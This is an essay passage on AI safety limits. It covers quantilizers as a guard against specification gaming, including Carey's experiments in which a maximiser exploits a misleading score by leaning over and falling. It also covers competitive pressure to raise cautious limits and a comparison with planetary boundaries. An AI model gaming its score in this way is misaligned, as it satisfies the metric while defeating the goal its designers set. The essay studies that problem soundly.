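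In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) finds that the guarantee holds when the score can overrate a plan but can't underrate it by more than a known amount. If a plan might be better than its score by any amount, the trusted range could be acceptable on average only because a few excellent plans make up for some terrible ones, and the quantilizer might then pick only the terrible ones. When the guarantee holds, no other way of choosing among the trusted plans has a better worst case.

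Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its score depended only on how far it leaned forward, so a maximiser learned to lean over and fall. The quantilizers learned from the human demonstrations that scored best. They outperformed the maximisers on the real goal in all three tasks, but only one did substantially better than simply copying people. It imitated the top 1% of demonstrations on the hopping task. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying.

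These experiments were small and used approximate quantilizers. The guarantee applied in theory to only one task, a pinball game, and that was one of the tasks on which the quantilizers trailed. The results suggest that the method improves on a maximiser's safety more reliably than it improves on the usefulness of the people it learns from. According to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, an AI research organisation, how to train a quantilizer in practice is an open problem.

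The trusted range also has to contain the plans people want. Suppose skilled workers would come up with a brilliant plan once in a million attempts, and the designers want the system to choose it at least 10% of the time. Then q can be no more than 1 in 100,000, and the bound on harm is 100,000 times the harm the workers would cause. A quantilizer could be a sensible compromise for ordinary work done a little better than usual, but it offers almost no protection for work that nobody has done before.

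### Pressure to raise the limit

Designers who find a limit low enough to be safe and high enough to be useful still have to keep it there while their competitors build similar systems. In the example, a developer who raises the limit from 10 to 50 gets 75% more output. Going from 50 to 100 adds another 29%, and going from 100 to 400, where the catastrophe happens, adds only 11%. The temptation to raise the limit therefore weakens as the limit rises, and a developer who understood the risks would have little to gain from going from 100 to 400.

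But a single developer who misjudges the line is enough to allow a catastrophe. If each of 20 developers has an independent 2% chance of setting the limit too high, the chance that at least one will is 33%. Caution has other drawbacks. Predicting side effects takes computing power and starting from a low limit takes time, so a developer in a hurry might leave out the measure altogether.

A conservative limit is also easy to raise because nothing usually happens when people exceed it. In the earlier example, the best estimate of the line is 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and the designers start with a limit of 60. If the system runs safely up to that limit and they then raise it to 80, the chance of a catastrophe is about 14%. Most likely, no catastrophe follows and they conclude that 60 was too cautious. They now know the line is above 80 and are more confident than before, but raising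 the limit by another 20 has a 41% chance of causing a catastrophe, about three times the chance from the first increase.

Environmental scientists have argued about a similar problem since 2009, when Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed nine planetary boundaries. These limits on pressures such as carbon dioxide, fertiliser runoff and species loss are meant to keep the Earth in roughly the stable state of the past 11,700 years. In *Thresholds risk prolonged degradation*, the ecologist Schlesinger (2009) warned that waiting until we approach such limits lets us "continue our bad habits until it's too late to change them". Early harm may be slight, but that is a poor reason to continue until the damage becomes serious. Schlesinger also thought the limit for nitrogen was arbitrary. The proposal allowed 25% of the amount people were then taking from the air, and he saw no reason why it shouldn't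 be 10% or 50%.

The main reply is that a boundary differs from the point of disaster. Rockström, Donges and colleagues explain in *Planetary Boundaries guide humanity's future on Earth* (2024) that each boundary sits at the cautious end of a zone of increasing risk, and that for some processes the risk rises gradually with no known tipping point. This leaves people time to react. The scientists behind the framework also intend it to complement local and regional environmental rules, so they don't regard everything below a boundary as acceptable. In *Time*, the journalist Bryan Walsh shared Schlesinger's worry about focusing on upper limits but expected clearer limits to be useful.

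The margins have not kept people within the boundaries. The first assessment found that people had crossed three, according to Resilience's *How defining planetary boundaries can transform our approach to growth*. The latest annual report, the Planetary Health Check (2026), puts the number at seven of nine. Thompson (2026) reports in *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them* that all seven are at their worst recorded values. Sangomla (2026) reports in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* that four, including climate change, are in the high-risk zone. Part of the rise from three to seven comes from new definitions and better data, since scientists did not quantify all nine until 2023.

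This record doesn't show that the boundaries encouraged the damage. Carbon dioxide passed its boundary of 350 parts per million in 1987, more than 20 years before anyone proposed that boundary, and has since reached 426. The record does suggest that a cautious limit has little effect if nobody enforces it and staying below it is expensive. Rockström and colleagues say that scientists set the boundaries on physical and biological grounds, without considering human needs or feasibility. That was a reasonable way to estimate what is safe, but it didn't address how people would do without the fuel and fertiliser. AI designers can at least build their limit into the system, though they or their competitors can also remove it.

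Schlesinger's broader worry, that serious harm can occur below a limit, proved correct for phosphorus. The original boundary was meant to stop phosphorus from depriving the oceans of oxygen, but critics pointed out that rivers and lakes would be badly damaged long before that happened. *Boundary issues*, an article in *Environmental Research Letters*, welcomed this kind of challenge. In 2015 the framework's authors kept the ocean boundary and added a lower, regional limit on the phosphorus that reaches soil through fertiliser. To do this, they had to decide that damage to fresh water mattered in its own right.

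Ozone is the clearest success. Concentrations over Antarctica fell below the boundary each spring, but governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible, and the decline stopped. Ozone is now one of the two processes still within their boundaries. The phase-out also applied to competing manufacturers, so a company that gave up the chemicals did not have to fear losing business to one that kept using them.
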